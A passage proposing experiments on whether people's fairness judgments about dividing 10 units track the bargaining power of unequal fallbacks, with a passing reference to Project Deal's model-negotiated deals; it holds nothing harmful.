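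It would be more useful to ask the judges, before they see the fallbacks, whether a party with a better fallback should get a larger share. Judges who say yes without knowing whom this helps are applying a principle they accept. If they say no but still shift their judgments in A's favour once they see its fallback, A's power is influencing them in a way they don't endorse.

Hiding information also has a drawback, because people can't object to a disadvantage they don't know about. In Project Deal, participants rated the weaker model's deals just as fair as the stronger model's. The same judges should therefore rate each division twice, before and after seeing each side's fallback.

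Researchers could also vary where A's fallback came from. If people give A 7 units when it found its side job by luck but much less when it took the job from B, they are distinguishing legitimate from illegitimate advantages, as Gauthier does. If they give A 7 units in both cases, they are probably responding to power alone.

A third test would repeat the training experiment with unequal fallbacks. Some groups would learn to divide the 10 units equally and others to divide them 7–3, and then both would judge the same new bargain between strangers. If they reached similar judgments that gave weight to the fallbacks, this would support bargaining accounts. If each group preferred the kind of division it had practised, a panel's approval of 7–3 would mostly reflect what its members were used to.
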